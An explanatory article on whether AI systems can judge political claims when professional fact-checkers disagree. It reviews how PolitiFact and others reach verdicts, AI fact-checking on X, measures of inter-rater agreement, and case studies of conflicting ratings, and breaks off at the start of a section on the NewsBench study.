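# Can AI systems judge political claims when expert fact-checkers disagree?

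## How political fact-checks are made and where AI has entered

In political fact-checking, reporters research a statement by a politician, a campaign or another public figure and publish a judgement on its accuracy. A statement specific enough to check against evidence is called a claim, and the judgement is called a verdict. Many fact-checkers choose the verdict from a fixed rating scale, such as the six grades from True to Pants on Fire at the American organisation PolitiFact. The Duke Reporters' Lab, which takes a yearly census of fact-checking projects, counted 437 active ones worldwide on 1 June 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*).

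AI systems now also issue verdicts on political claims to anyone who asks, and researchers usually score these systems by comparing their verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. How useful this comparison is depends on how the fact-checkers reach their verdicts.

### One claim in five steps

On 18 September 2026 the campaign of Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat trying to return to the US Senate, released an ad in which a voter said that the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, had voted "to kick 490,000 Ohioans off their healthcare". Three weeks later PolitiFact rated the claim Half True, in an article by Jacobson (2026), *Are 490,000 Ohioans losing healthcare because of Husted?*

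**Choosing the claim.** PolitiFact's journalists comb through speeches, ads, news stories and social media, and can check only a small part of what they find. *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* lists the questions they ask about a statement: Does it rest on a verifiable fact? Does it seem misleading? Is it significant? Will people repeat it? Would a typical listener wonder whether it is true? A Senate campaign ad with a large, precise number easily meets these criteria. But the questions call for news judgement, and two newsrooms can answer them differently. PolitiFact tries to check both parties "without keeping count", and says it checks the party in power more often.

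**Deciding what the claim means.** The voter's line asserts that Husted cast a certain vote, that 490,000 people lose coverage, and that the vote is the cause. The vote was for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, which reduced projected spending on Medicaid (public insurance for poorer and disabled Americans) and did not extend enhanced subsidies for insurance under the Affordable Care Act. A fact-checker has to decide whether leaving a subsidy out of a bill counts as voting to kick people off their insurance, and whether the number reports something that has happened or is shorthand for a forecast. The claim is fairly well supported as a forecast, but taken literally it describes losses that nobody had yet counted.

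**Gathering evidence.** PolitiFact contacts the speaker, looks up other fact-checkers' findings, searches databases, consults experts and prefers original documents to second-hand reports. Brown's campaign pointed to Husted's vote. The best independent figure came from KFF, a nonpartisan health policy think tank, which estimated that 350,000 to 580,000 Ohioans could lose insurance from the Medicaid changes and the missing subsidies combined. The ad's number is slightly above the middle of that range.

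Fact-checkers differ in how they gather evidence. *The methodologies of fact-checking*, an archived Ballotpedia comparison from the 2010s, reports that PolitiFact relied heavily on subject experts, while Glenn Kessler of the Washington Post preferred to use his own judgement. Because some fact-checkers also read earlier fact-checks, two organisations that reach the same verdict may not have done so independently.

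A PolitiFact reporter proposes a rating and agrees on it with an editor, and then two more editors join them. The group discusses whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker offered proof, and how PolitiFact rated similar statements before. The three editors vote, and two votes decide the rating, according to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019). The researcher Lucas Graves sat in on 25 of these meetings. According to Ballotpedia's summary of his account, most took 10 to 15 minutes and ended unanimously, but some ran for hours, and once an indecisive panelist had to be replaced before the group could decide.

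In the Ohio case, this step seems to have left the most room for judgment. Jacobson describes the number as broadly in line with credible estimates but also stresses that it is a projection that could change. A panel that gave less weight to the missing word "projected" could have rated the claim one grade higher while accepting the same figures.

**Publishing.** The finished check carries the grade at the top, a short summary, the full article and a list of sources. PolitiFact accepts correction requests after publication. Members of the International Fact-Checking Network, the field's main professional body, must document their checks well enough for others to replicate the findings, according to its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). A reader can look up KFF's range, but the editors' weighing of it is harder to replicate. PolitiFact's scale, the Truth-O-Meter, also doesn't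 show a degree of confidence, so a Half True that passed by three votes to none carries the same label as one that passed by two to one.

### The organisations, and what has become of them

Four American fact-checkers appear often in research on fact-checking. The reporter Brooks Jackson and the academic Kathleen Hall Jamieson founded FactCheck.org in 2003 with backing from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. It explains its findings in prose, without a rating scale. PolitiFact began in 2007 as a project of a Florida newspaper, and the nonprofit Poynter Institute has run it since 2018. The Washington Post Fact Checker, which also began in 2007, gave misleading claims one to four "Pinocchios". Snopes became known on the early web for debunking hoaxes and viral myths, and political claims are only part of its work.

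PolitiFact still works as it used to. It organised its widest network of local partners so far for the 2026 midterm elections, as Sanders (2026) announced in *PolitiFact announces national partner network to cover critical midterm races*. On 3 December 2026 it gave a Pants on Fire rating to President Trump's claim that officials had purposely published fake growth figures before the election. Jacobson (2026), in *No, economic growth data was not purposefully faked*, traced the change in the figures to a routine update that the administration itself had scheduled. Snopes was also still publishing in 2026, as shown by a column, excerpted by Welborn (2026) as *The Professional Fact-Check Is Dead*, in which T. Becket Adams mocks one of its recent checks.

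Kessler, the main author of the Post's column since 2011, took a buyout and left in July 2025. The news site Indicator reported at the time that the paper had named no successor, and Ryan writes that the Post then abandoned the column. Any dataset that uses Pinocchios as its answer key now relies on a scale that nobody at the Post is applying to new claims.

The fact-checking field is shrinking, though slowly. Ryan counts more than 30 projects that stopped in 2025 and 10 that started. One likely cause is Meta's decision to end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Meta, which owns Facebook, used to pay outside fact-checkers to rate posts on its platforms, and decided for itself what to do with the posts they rated false. In January 2025 it announced that it would replace the US programme with notes by ordinary users, as Glauser (2026) recounts in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking,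 Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* Many of the programmes that Meta supports in other countries were still running in mid-2026, according to PolitiFact (2026).

### How AI verdicts reach the public

The simplest way to check a political claim with AI is to paste the claim into a chatbot and ask whether it is true. These exchanges are private, so outsiders can say little about how often they happen or how good the answers are.

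On the social network X, users can publicly ask an AI system to check a post. They reply to the post and tag Grok, the chatbot built into X, or Perplexity, an AI search tool, and the system answers in the thread, where later readers can see it. The practice grew quickly after Grok's arrival in March 2025. Indicator reports that the economist Thomas Renault and his colleagues Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand put the number of such requests in the first six months at almost 1.4 million. For comparison, PolitiFact has about 20 fact-checkers, according to INMA's *Everyone Needs a Fact-Checker* (2026).

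AI systems also write Community Notes, the short corrections that X attaches to a post once enough users who normally disagree with one another have rated the note helpful. X began allowing automated writers in September 2025. Their share of all notes with "helpful" status rose from an average of 11% in December to about 18% in early January, by Indicator's count. Human raters decide whether the public sees an AI-written note, whereas Grok's replies to users who tag it are posted without that review.

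An AI verdict involves the same five steps, but they work differently. The user chooses the claim, often in the middle of an argument. The system picks one interpretation and may not mention that there was another. Its evidence comes from its training or a quick search. The grade may be a plain "yes" or "mostly", with no fixed scale, and publication takes seconds. Nobody calls the speaker, no panel of editors reviews the verdict, and there is usually no record of how the organisation handled similar claims in the past.

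AI verdicts may also be displacing human ones. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used Community Notes activity from the three months before Grok's launch to project later activity, then compared the projection with what happened. Requests for notes, the number of contributors, notes written and ratings given were all significantly lower than projected, according to Indicator. The comparison depends on the assumption that nothing else changed in the spring of 2025. Renault and his colleagues saw a similar fall in proposed notes but say their data do not establish the cause. If the effect is real, there will be fewer human verdicts to test AI systems against as those systems spread.

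### Ground truth and reference verdicts

Researchers in this field nearly always score an AI system against a reference verdict, which is the verdict that a fact-checker or group of raters gave to the same claim. The reference verdict often matches the ground truth, which is the correct answer itself, so the two are easy to confuse.

Fact-checkers can agree on the evidence and still rate a claim differently. A senator said that a majority of Americans are conservative. In the poll that PolitiFact cited, 40% called themselves conservative, 35% moderate and 21% liberal. PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly True and later changed that to Half True. Brooks Jackson wrote in 2012, in a passage that Ballotpedia reproduces, that FactCheck.org would have called it false, though he noted that conservatives were the largest of the three groups. Nobody disputed the poll, and 40% is not a majority. An AI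 system that answered "false" would still have been marked wrong if graded against PolitiFact's ratings, but right if graded against FactCheck.org's judgment. An answer of "half true" would have been marked wrong under PolitiFact's first rating and right after the revision.

The same caution applies to a figure that Glauser cites from the study by Renault and colleagues. Grok and Perplexity judged as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had marked as misleading. This is the rate at which the bots disagreed with Community Notes, which may differ from the rate at which they were wrong. The bots may have missed a falsehood in most of those cases, or the note may have overreached in some of them, and the percentage alone can't show how often each happened.

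Suppose that 100 claims are each simply true or false, and that a fact-checker gets 90 of them right. If AI systems are scored by how often they agree with the fact-checker, a system that is right on all 100 claims scores 90%, while one that copies the fact-checker, mistakes included, scores 100%. A system that scores only 50% must be wrong on at least 40 claims, because the fact-checker's 10 errors can explain at most 10 of the 50 disagreements. Agreement with fact-checkers can therefore show that an AI system is worse than they are, but it cannot by itself show that a system is better.

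For some claims, it is not obvious what the ground truth would be. In a few years, someone may be able to count how many Ohioans lost insurance because of the 2025 law. But PolitiFact rates statements on the information available at the time, so a final count of 200,000 would show that the ad's prediction was wrong, not that Half True was the wrong rating in October 2026.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

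Asking whether AI can "judge political claims" may first mean asking whether its verdicts match those of fact-checkers. Researchers can measure this by counting agreements, as long as they say which fact-checkers they mean. For the Ohio ad, a system matches PolitiFact if its verdict is Half True.

It is harder to judge whether an AI is right when fact-checkers disagree. If one organisation rates a claim Half True and another rates it False, no single verdict matches both, so counting matches can't show whether the AI is right. Someone has to show that one verdict fits the evidence better, that the two organisations were answering different questions, or that the right answer is a range of verdicts.

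A system could do well on both counts, and people on both political sides might still lack reason to accept its verdict. Professional fact-checkers have not solved this problem either. In *PolitiFact TILTS Dramatically Against Trump and Republicans In Its 'Fact Checking'*, written for the conservative site NewsBusters, Graham (2026) tallies PolitiFact's ratings of officials by party and finds a "liberal agenda" in the pattern. The tally does not establish bias, since a gap between the parties could also come from what politicians said or which statements PolitiFact picked. But it is decent evidence of distrust, and an AI system trained or scored on PolitiFact's verdicts would face the same complaint.

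Cameron Martel of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues found that Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning participants alike preferred expert fact-checkers to laypeople by default, Glauser reports. Juries of laypeople could match or exceed the experts in perceived trustworthiness if they were large, had consulted one another and had equal numbers from each side. This suggests that acceptance depends on how a verdict is reached as well as on the credentials of whoever gives it. In an earlier experiment by Martel with more than 14,000 Americans, warning labels on false headlines cut sharing by over 16% even among people with little trust in fact-checkers. An AI verdict could likewise change what people share without giving them a good reason to believe it.

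## How often fact-checkers agree

How often an AI system agrees with a fact-checker is hard to interpret without knowing how often human fact-checkers agree with one another. Suppose a system gives the same grade as PolitiFact on 70% of claims. It is clearly doing worse than other professional fact-checkers if they match PolitiFact 95% of the time, but just as well if they also match it only 70% of the time.

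Estimates of how often fact-checkers agree vary widely with how researchers define agreement. Agreement is 95% or more when researchers check only whether two fact-checkers both found something wrong with a claim. The two give the same grade about two thirds of the time, which is less impressive after accounting for agreement by chance.

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of claims that two fact-checkers graded the same. It can be misleading when both use one particular grade for most claims, because they will then often agree by chance.

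Suppose two fact-checkers rate the same 100 claims. Each rates 80 false and 20 not false, and they agree on 80 claims. If they had assigned ratings at random in the same proportions, they would both have said "false" on 64% of the claims (0.8 × 0.8) and "not false" on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), for a total of 68% agreement by chance.

Chance-corrected agreement measures how far the checkers got beyond that. The usual statistic for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

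κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

The low value reflects real disagreement over which claims are not false. Given the totals, both checkers must have said "false" on 70 claims and "not false" on 10, and they split on the other 20. So when one checker says "not false", the other agrees only half the time. The 80% figure obscures this because most of the agreement is on claims both called false.

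Kappa is also imperfect, partly because it depends on the mix of claims. If each checker had rated half of the claims false and they had still agreed on 80%, the agreement expected by luck would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60. Fact-checkers mostly pick doubtful claims, so the same percentage agreement tends to give a lower kappa in their archives than it would on an even mix. The basic version of kappa also treats all mismatches alike, so False against Pants on Fire counts as much as True against Pants on Fire.

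For three or more raters, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which works on the same principle. Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing ratings and can count close ratings as partial agreement. Other researchers report a correlation, r, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. A correlation doesn't reflect differences in strictness. If one checker always grades one step more harshly than another, their ratings correlate perfectly even though they never give the same grade.

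### Did both find something wrong?

The highest agreement figures come from campaign ads. Michelle Amazeen compared how FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Washington Post Fact Checker judged claims in ads from the 2008 and 2012 presidential elections. She merged all degrees of inaccuracy, so ratings of Half True and Pants on Fire both counted as "inaccurate".

The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* lists 53 claims from 2008 and 97 from 2012 that at least two of the three organisations had checked. The lowest agreement for any combination was 95%, between the Post and PolitiFact in 2012, which reflects one disagreement in 19 claims. All three had checked only 23 of the claims across both elections, and they agreed on every one.

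Chance can't explain much of the 98% agreement. If three quarters of the claims were inaccurate, random grading in the same proportion would produce 62.5% agreement, so 98% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.95. Merging the grades into two categories explains more of it. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) cites Amazeen's 2008 study for a correlation of 0.66 between FactCheck.org and PolitiFact when the verdicts keep their separate grades. Converting FactCheck.org's prose verdicts into grades may have added some noise. Still, Amazeen found near-perfect agreement on whether the ads were inaccurate and much looser agreement on how inaccurate they were.

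Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found a similar pattern in statements Donald Trump made during his first term as president. Of 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, they found 77.4% in the Post's database of 30,573 false or misleading Trump claims. They describe the two organisations as in nearly complete agreement on whether statements were false.

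Part of that agreement comes from how the comparison was set up. The database that Markowitz and colleagues received contained only statements rated two to four Pinocchios. If the Post had checked one of the 513 statements and found it true, the database would not have included it, and the researchers would have counted it as unchecked.

Their other comparisons are more informative, though smaller. They searched the database for the exact wording of 64 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, and found one of them. They also drew 100 PolitiFact checks at random. FactCheck.org had covered 21 of those statements and Snopes had covered eight of the 21, and neither contradicted PolitiFact on whether a statement was true or false. That is reassuring, but even if fact-checkers conflicted on 10% of claims, a sample of 21 would contain no conflicts about one time in nine.

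### Did they give the same grade?

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared the grades that PolitiFact and the Post gave to the same statements. Among 1,503 fact-checks from 2013 to 2016, Lim found 77 statements that both organisations had covered, which account for 154 of the fact-checks, or about one in ten. The two organisations gave the same grade to 49 of the 77 statements and similar grades to another 22. They agreed fairly often on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements in the Half True and Mostly False range.

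The level of agreement after correcting for chance is less certain. Lim's working paper reported a kappa of 0.52, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), and Lim described that as much lower than social scientists accept when they code data. The published article's abstract omits the number, and Allen and colleagues cite the article for agreement "as low as 0.47". Either value is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Poynter (2017) called the preliminary study "imperfect in its conclusions" but acknowledged that it had revived an old debate among fact-checkers about whether to use ratings at all.

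Markowitz and colleagues also found most of the disagreement in the middle of the scale. Across 109 Trump statements rated by both outlets, PolitiFact's Truth-O-Meter ratings and the Post's Pinocchio counts correlated at 0.451. The Post almost always gave a correspondingly harsh grade to statements PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but its grades for Half True statements looked close to random. Most mismatches were one grade wide, and only six were two grades wide. One wide gap concerned Trump's statement that he had won awards for environmental protection. The Post gave it four Pinocchios, while PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State.

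The correlation of 0.451 probably understates how well the two organisations agree in general. Each organisation's grades here cover only statements it found at least partly wrong, and correlations shrink when the data cover only a narrow part of the scale.

Agreement may also depend on the issue. Marietta, Barker and Bowser, in *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (2015), read what PolitiFact, the Post and FactCheck.org had published on three disputed subjects: whether the climate is changing, how much racism still matters, and what the national debt will lead to. The organisations agreed about climate change and disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had covered racism. Marietta and colleagues concluded that fact-checks are of limited use to a citizen deciding which version of a disputed reality to believe. Three hand-picked subjects can't establish a general rate of disagreement,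 but they suggest that an average hides large differences between topics.

The pattern also appears in Brazil. Lelo (2023), in *Assessing the consistency of fact-checking in political debates*, compared five organisations that checked the 2022 presidential debates. Of 600 fact-checks, 142 overlapped with another organisation's work, and the verdicts agreed in 97 of those. Lelo calls this a widespread lack of consistency and attributes it to conflicting methods and different interpretations of what the candidates said.

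### From 228 differences to one conflict

The largest comparison of two American fact-checkers produced the most optimistic conclusion. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, collected 11,639 articles from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, dating from January 2016 to August 2022. A program paired claims whose wording was similar enough, using a cut-off tuned on Lim's hand-matched pairs. The researchers counted PolitiFact's Pants on Fire rating as False because Snopes has no equivalent.

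The program found a PolitiFact match for 749 of the Snopes claims. The two organisations had given identical ratings to 521 of them, or 69.6%, and different ratings to 228. The researchers then read the 228 cases and sorted them by cause:

| Why the ratings differed | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more kinds of rating | 98 | Snopes can use labels such as Miscaptioned, Scam or Satire |
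| The organisations focused on different things | 59 | Did members of Congress vote themselves a 21% pay raise? |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 | "Five people died" in the Capitol riot against "only one person died" |
| One organisation published earlier | 13 | Did the rapper DMX have a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack? |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 | Ben Carson on stripping voters of citizenship |

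The one contradiction concerned a 2014 column in which Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked a claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes thought "anyone" referred to immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, but PolitiFact pointed out that the word could mean any American and rated the claim Mostly False.

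From this, Lee and colleagues conclude that Snopes and PolitiFact agree to a high degree, with one conflict in 749 matching claims. Whether that is fair depends on which of the 228 differences in ratings should be discounted. The 57 pairs that were about different claims should clearly be excluded, and there is a good case for excluding the 98 that stem from Snopes's extra labels. Of the remaining 594 pairs, 521 (88%) have identical ratings.

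The 59 differences of focus are harder to dismiss. On the congressional pay raise, both organisations knew that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because a 2022 spending bill had increased the budgets for lawmakers' offices. The two articles don't conflict on any fact, but they differ over how much credit to give a partly relevant one. That kind of judgement separates neighbouring grades, and Lim would have counted the difference as a disagreement.

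The program that matched the claims also made mistakes. Lee and colleagues read the pairs whose ratings differed and found that a quarter were not about the same claim. They did not do the same check on the 521 pairs with identical ratings. Most of the articles rate their claim False or Mostly False, so two different claims that the program wrongly paired would often have had the same rating and been counted as an agreement.

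An organisation's ratings can also vary with who writes them. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) show in an appendix, *Rating preference across authors*, that some Snopes writers gave unusually many extreme ratings while others more often chose the middle of the scale. The writers may only have covered different subjects. But part of the disagreement between organisations could also come from differences between individual writers, which would exist within each newsroom too.

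### Three fact-checkers and the same 207 articles

All the comparisons above rely on claims that two organisations had both chosen to check. Jennifer Allen and her colleagues instead gave all their fact-checkers the same articles. Facebook supplied links to 796 articles that its software had picked because they concerned civic or health topics, looked likely to be misleading, or were spreading widely. The researchers removed dead links and articles without a factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, then randomly selected 207 of the rest.

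Allen and colleagues hired three experienced freelance fact-checkers, who read each article in full, identified its central claim and researched it online. Each fact-checker classified the article as True, Misleading, False or Not sure. They also rated it on seven scales for qualities such as accuracy and reliability, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one score. The fact-checkers first rated 20 articles as a trial and discussed those on which they differed widely. According to the researchers, the discussion showed that the disagreements were reasoned and not due to sloppiness. The fact-checkers then rated the remaining articles without talking to one another.

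All three fact-checkers chose the same category for 49.3% of the articles. Exactly two agreed on another 42.0%, and each chose a different category for the remaining 8.7%. On average, any two fact-checkers agreed on about 63% of the articles. They would have agreed on roughly 41% by chance, so Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38.

The three fact-checkers' averaged scores correlated with one another at 0.62, with individual pairs ranging from 0.53 to 0.81. The correlation was 0.69 for the 98 non-political articles and 0.56 for the 109 political ones. To check whether these three fact-checkers were unusual, the researchers had four professional journalists rate the same articles. The journalists' ratings correlated with one another at 0.67, and their average correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.81. A panel's average seems to be considerably more stable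 than any one member's judgment.

This is the best evidence available on how much professional fact-checkers differ when they can't choose their claims, but it has limits. The fact-checkers rated articles, so they had to decide which claim was central, a step that isn't needed when rating a single quoted sentence. They also worked without editors, whereas a panel decides each PolitiFact rating, which may reduce the effect of individual differences. The researchers could not audit how Facebook had chosen the articles.

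### A crowd against the professionals

Allen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether ordinary people could do the same job. In February 2020 they recruited 1,128 Americans through the online labour market Mechanical Turk, and each rated 20 articles on the same seven scales. The participants saw only the headline and the opening sentence, and half also saw which site had published the article. They did no research and took about 36 seconds per article on average.

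The researchers then simulated small crowds by drawing equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and averaging their ratings. When people could see the publisher, the average rating of a crowd of eight correlated with the average of the three fact-checkers at 0.58, not significantly lower than the 0.62 among the fact-checkers themselves. With 22 people, the correlation rose to 0.66, significantly higher than the fact-checkers' 0.62. Individuals did much worse and often misjudged headlines.

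The comparison somewhat favors the crowd, though. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, while the 0.62 is a correlation between individual fact-checkers. An average is less noisy than a single fact-checker's scores, so other ratings tend to correlate with it more strongly. If the three fact-checkers' scores are equally spread out and each pair correlates at 0.62, a fourth fact-checker of the same quality should correlate with their average at about 0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3), or 0.72. The crowd of 22 reached 0.66. By the same arithmetic, its correlation with a single fact-checker would be about 0.57, slightly below the 0.62 between fact-checkers.

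The crowd compares better with an individual fact-checker on political articles. The fact-checkers' ratings of these articles correlated with each other at only 0.56, so a fourth fact-checker's ratings should correlate with their average at about 0.67. The crowd agreed with the fact-checkers about as much on political articles as on non-political ones, which puts its correlation close to 0.67. Two dozen people glancing at a headline may therefore predict a panel's average rating of political news about as well as another fact-checker would.

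The crowd did worse on articles that the fact-checkers disagreed about. The researchers measured how often a crowd would rate a randomly chosen article that most of the fact-checkers had called true above one that most had not. The figure was 90% to 92% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and 74% to 78% for articles on which they were split. An AI system would presumably show a similar drop, and it would be unclear from the drop alone whether the system was making mistakes or the majority verdict was a poor standard.

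Allen and colleagues warn against treating a single fact-checker's decision as final, and against the common practice of using one fact-checker's ratings as ground truth when training AI models.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The percentage of identical grades is surprisingly similar from study to study:

| Study | What the researchers compared | Identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Lim | PolitiFact and the Post on 77 statements | 64% |
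| Lee and colleagues | Snopes and PolitiFact on 749 matched claims, before adjustment | 70% |
| Lelo | Five Brazilian organisations, 142 overlapping fact-checks | 68% |
| Allen and colleagues | Three hired fact-checkers on 207 articles, average pair | 63% |

These numbers are close partly by coincidence, because the rating scales differ. But the researchers drew very different conclusions from them. Lelo saw a widespread lack of consistency in a rate of 68%, while Lee and colleagues started from 70% and concluded that agreement was almost perfect.

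Much of the contrast with Amazeen's figures comes from merging grades. If most disagreements are one grade wide, as Markowitz and colleagues found, then merging five or six grades into two will remove most of them. But when Lee and colleagues reduced the ratings to "real" and "fake", agreement rose only from 69.6% to 74.2%, presumably because Snopes labels such as Mixture and Satire fit neither group.

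Agreement also depends on who picked the claims. Organisations tend to choose statements that they can check and that look wrong, and a statement that two organisations choose independently is probably an especially clear target. That may be why Lim's kappa of about 0.5 is higher than the 0.38 in Allen and colleagues' study, although the percentages of identical verdicts are nearly the same. The fact-checkers hired for Allen and colleagues' study had to rate whatever Facebook's software had picked out, and with fewer categories they were more likely to agree by chance.

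Lee and colleagues had good reasons for many of the adjustments they made after the fact. But researchers who count an AI system's mismatches with PolitiFact usually don't excuse those that arose from a difference in focus or timing. If only human fact-checkers get these adjustments, AI systems will look worse than they are. A fair comparison would apply the same adjustments to both or to neither.

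Finally, fact-checkers read one another's work. Snopes rated the claim about DMX's vaccination Unproven. Three days later, PolitiFact cited the Snopes check but rated the claim False. More often, though, borrowed research will lead to matching ratings. Fernández-Roldan and Teira (2024) argue in *The epistemic status of reproducibility in political fact-checking* that political fact-checkers do not currently deliver reproducible results. Agreement between organisations that share their research can't refute this.

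Markowitz and colleagues ran a test that avoids this problem. The four researchers separately investigated ten statements that both PolitiFact and the Post had checked, without using any published fact-checks as sources. All four agreed on eight statements. On the other two, three reached the same verdict, while the fourth leaned towards "false" but found the evidence too ambiguous to say so. Their results matched the published ones, although ten statements is a very small sample.

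Larger datasets should eventually allow better estimates. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) contains 118,112 fact-checked claims from 39 organisations that publish in English, with articles from 1995 to 2025. More than one organisation had investigated 2,977 of the claims, about four times as many overlapping claims as Lee and colleagues had. Altuncu and colleagues built the dataset partly for studies of consistency and kept the overlapping verdicts separate. The Post is missing because its paywall blocked their software.

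Anyone who computes an agreement rate from FACTors will have to be careful with its standardised ratings. The researchers translated the original verdicts directly for 72,309 of the fact-checks. For the rest, they mostly used a language model that chose the right label about 85% of the time in testing. If two organisations gave the same verdict and the model labelled both, with independent errors, it would get both labels right only about 72% of the time, so some of the apparent disagreement would come from the model. The researchers also matched claims automatically and did not check all the matches by hand, so some pairs will again be about different claims.

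Even a high, well-measured rate of agreement could be interpreted in different ways. In 2013 the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers' methods don't meet scientific standards. Amazeen defended fact-checking in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015), partly by arguing that fact-checkers agree with one another. Uscinski replied in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* (2015) that shared political biases could explain the agreement just as easily as shared access to the truth.

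Allen and colleagues' results are evidence against the strongest version of that reply, because crowds that were half Republican gave ratings similar to the professionals'. But Democrats matched the fact-checkers more closely than Republicans did, even on non-political articles. That could mean the Democrats in the sample were better at spotting false headlines, or that the fact-checkers shared some of their assumptions, and agreement data are not enough to tell which.

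Uscinski also objects that Amazeen ignores the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or contested causes. Fact-checkers can agree on a forecast like the one in the Ohio healthcare ad before anyone can verify it.

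## How one statement can support different verdicts

Much of the disagreement between fact-checkers begins when they decide what a statement asserts, before they choose a verdict. The same words can often assert several things. An AI system also has to choose an interpretation, and if it reads the statement differently from a fact-checker, their verdicts can differ even when both have the facts right.

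### Decisions that come before the grade

A fact-checker has to work out what a statement's words refer to. "Anyone", for example, may mean any person or any member of the group the speaker was just discussing. The fact-checker also has to decide what evidence to accept. A 2025 commentary from AEI, a right-leaning think tank, objects that FactCheck.org relied on one economist's remark and some unnamed experts when it called President Trump's case for higher tariffs on European goods misleading. Whether readers find that evidence adequate will depend on whether they accept expert opinion on trade or want data.

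The date matters too. It may explain the different verdicts on DMX's vaccination, and a statement about unemployment can become outdated within a month.

Many political statements are literally true but leave a false impression. FactCheck.org's editors call such statements "misleading" rather than false, according to the American Press Institute. A fact-checker who uses a rating scale has to decide how much the false impression should lower the rating, which depends on what they think listeners took the statement to mean.

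A sentence can also look like a factual claim without quite being one. In *Fact-opinion differentiation*, Mettler and Mondak (2024) define a statement of fact as one that objective evidence can prove or disprove, so "2 + 2 = 22" is a false statement of fact. An opinion depends on values and preferences. They also discuss borderline cases, such as the statement that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism, which is a forecast about a policy. Another is that voter fraud "has undermined the results of our elections". Investigators can count fraudulent votes, but people can disagree about how many it takes to undermine a result. Causal claims raise a similar difficulty. The Ohio healthcare ad blamed one senator's vote for a loss of coverage, although a bill needs many votes to pass.

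### Ben Carson's "anyone"

The one direct contradiction between Snopes and PolitiFact arose from a 2014 column on immigration by Ben Carson, who later joined Trump's cabinet. Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and have their citizenship revoked. Just before that sentence, he argued that people who refuse to follow the rules should lose their chance of legal status, and just after it, he returned to illegal immigration. Social media posts later quoted him as saying that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship.

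Snopes described the Carson quotation as a slight paraphrase and judged that the context clearly pointed to illegal immigrants. At PolitiFact, O'Rourke (2019), in *It’s not clear Ben Carson suggested illegal immigrants should be stripped*, found that Carson could have meant naturalised citizens, Americans in general, or illegal immigrants. None of these readings fits the sentence well, because it is unclear where the government would deport an American citizen, and illegal immigrants have no citizenship to lose.

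Lee and colleagues trace the conflicting ratings to the word "anyone", but O'Rourke gave a second reason for Mostly False: the post put quotation marks around words that Carson apparently never used. So the claim contains two assertions, one about Carson's words and one about his meaning. Both organisations used the same column, and Snopes also noted that the wording differed but gave the difference less weight.

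PolitiFact asked Carson's department what he meant, but the spokesman did not answer. Even a clear answer in 2019 would not have shown how people understood the column in 2014, which is what matters if the question is whether the post misrepresented it.

### The 21% pay rise

In March 2022 Congress passed a large spending bill, and commentators complained that it had given itself a 21% raise while prices were soaring. Four organisations looked into this and described it in four ways:

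- Curet (2022), in *Claim is false that members of Congress got a pay raise*, gave PolitiFact's verdict as False.
- Snopes' *Did Congress ‘Give Itself a 21% Raise’ in 2022?* has the rating Mostly False. (Lee and colleagues report these two ratings the wrong way round.)
- FactCheck.org's *Spending Bill Includes Pay Raise for Staffers, Not Members of Congress* has no grade, but criticises posts for "implying" that members had raised their own pay.
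- The News Literacy Project's *No, Congress didn’t vote to give itself a 21% pay raise* carries the label "misleading".

All four agreed that the bill did not change members' salaries and raised House office budgets by 21%. Curet and Snopes gave the same total, $774.4 million.

The verdicts depend partly on the wording of the claim. The Instagram post that PolitiFact checked told people in Congress, "you just gave yourself a 21% raise". PolitiFact's summary changed "raise" to "pay raise", which excludes increases in office budgets. Other posts did say "pay raise", so the summary fits what many people were sharing, but it makes a False rating easier to reach.

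Even on the generous reading, the claim is not fully accurate, because the 21% increase applies only to the House. Snopes also reports that the equivalent Senate budget rose from $461 million to $486.3 million. Together, the two chambers' budgets rose from $1,101 million to $1,260.7 million, or 14.5%.

### "Most states" and the UN Security Council

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models answer questions about the news. An AI system extracted claims from the answers, and specialists with fact-checking experience judged whether the evidence supported each one.

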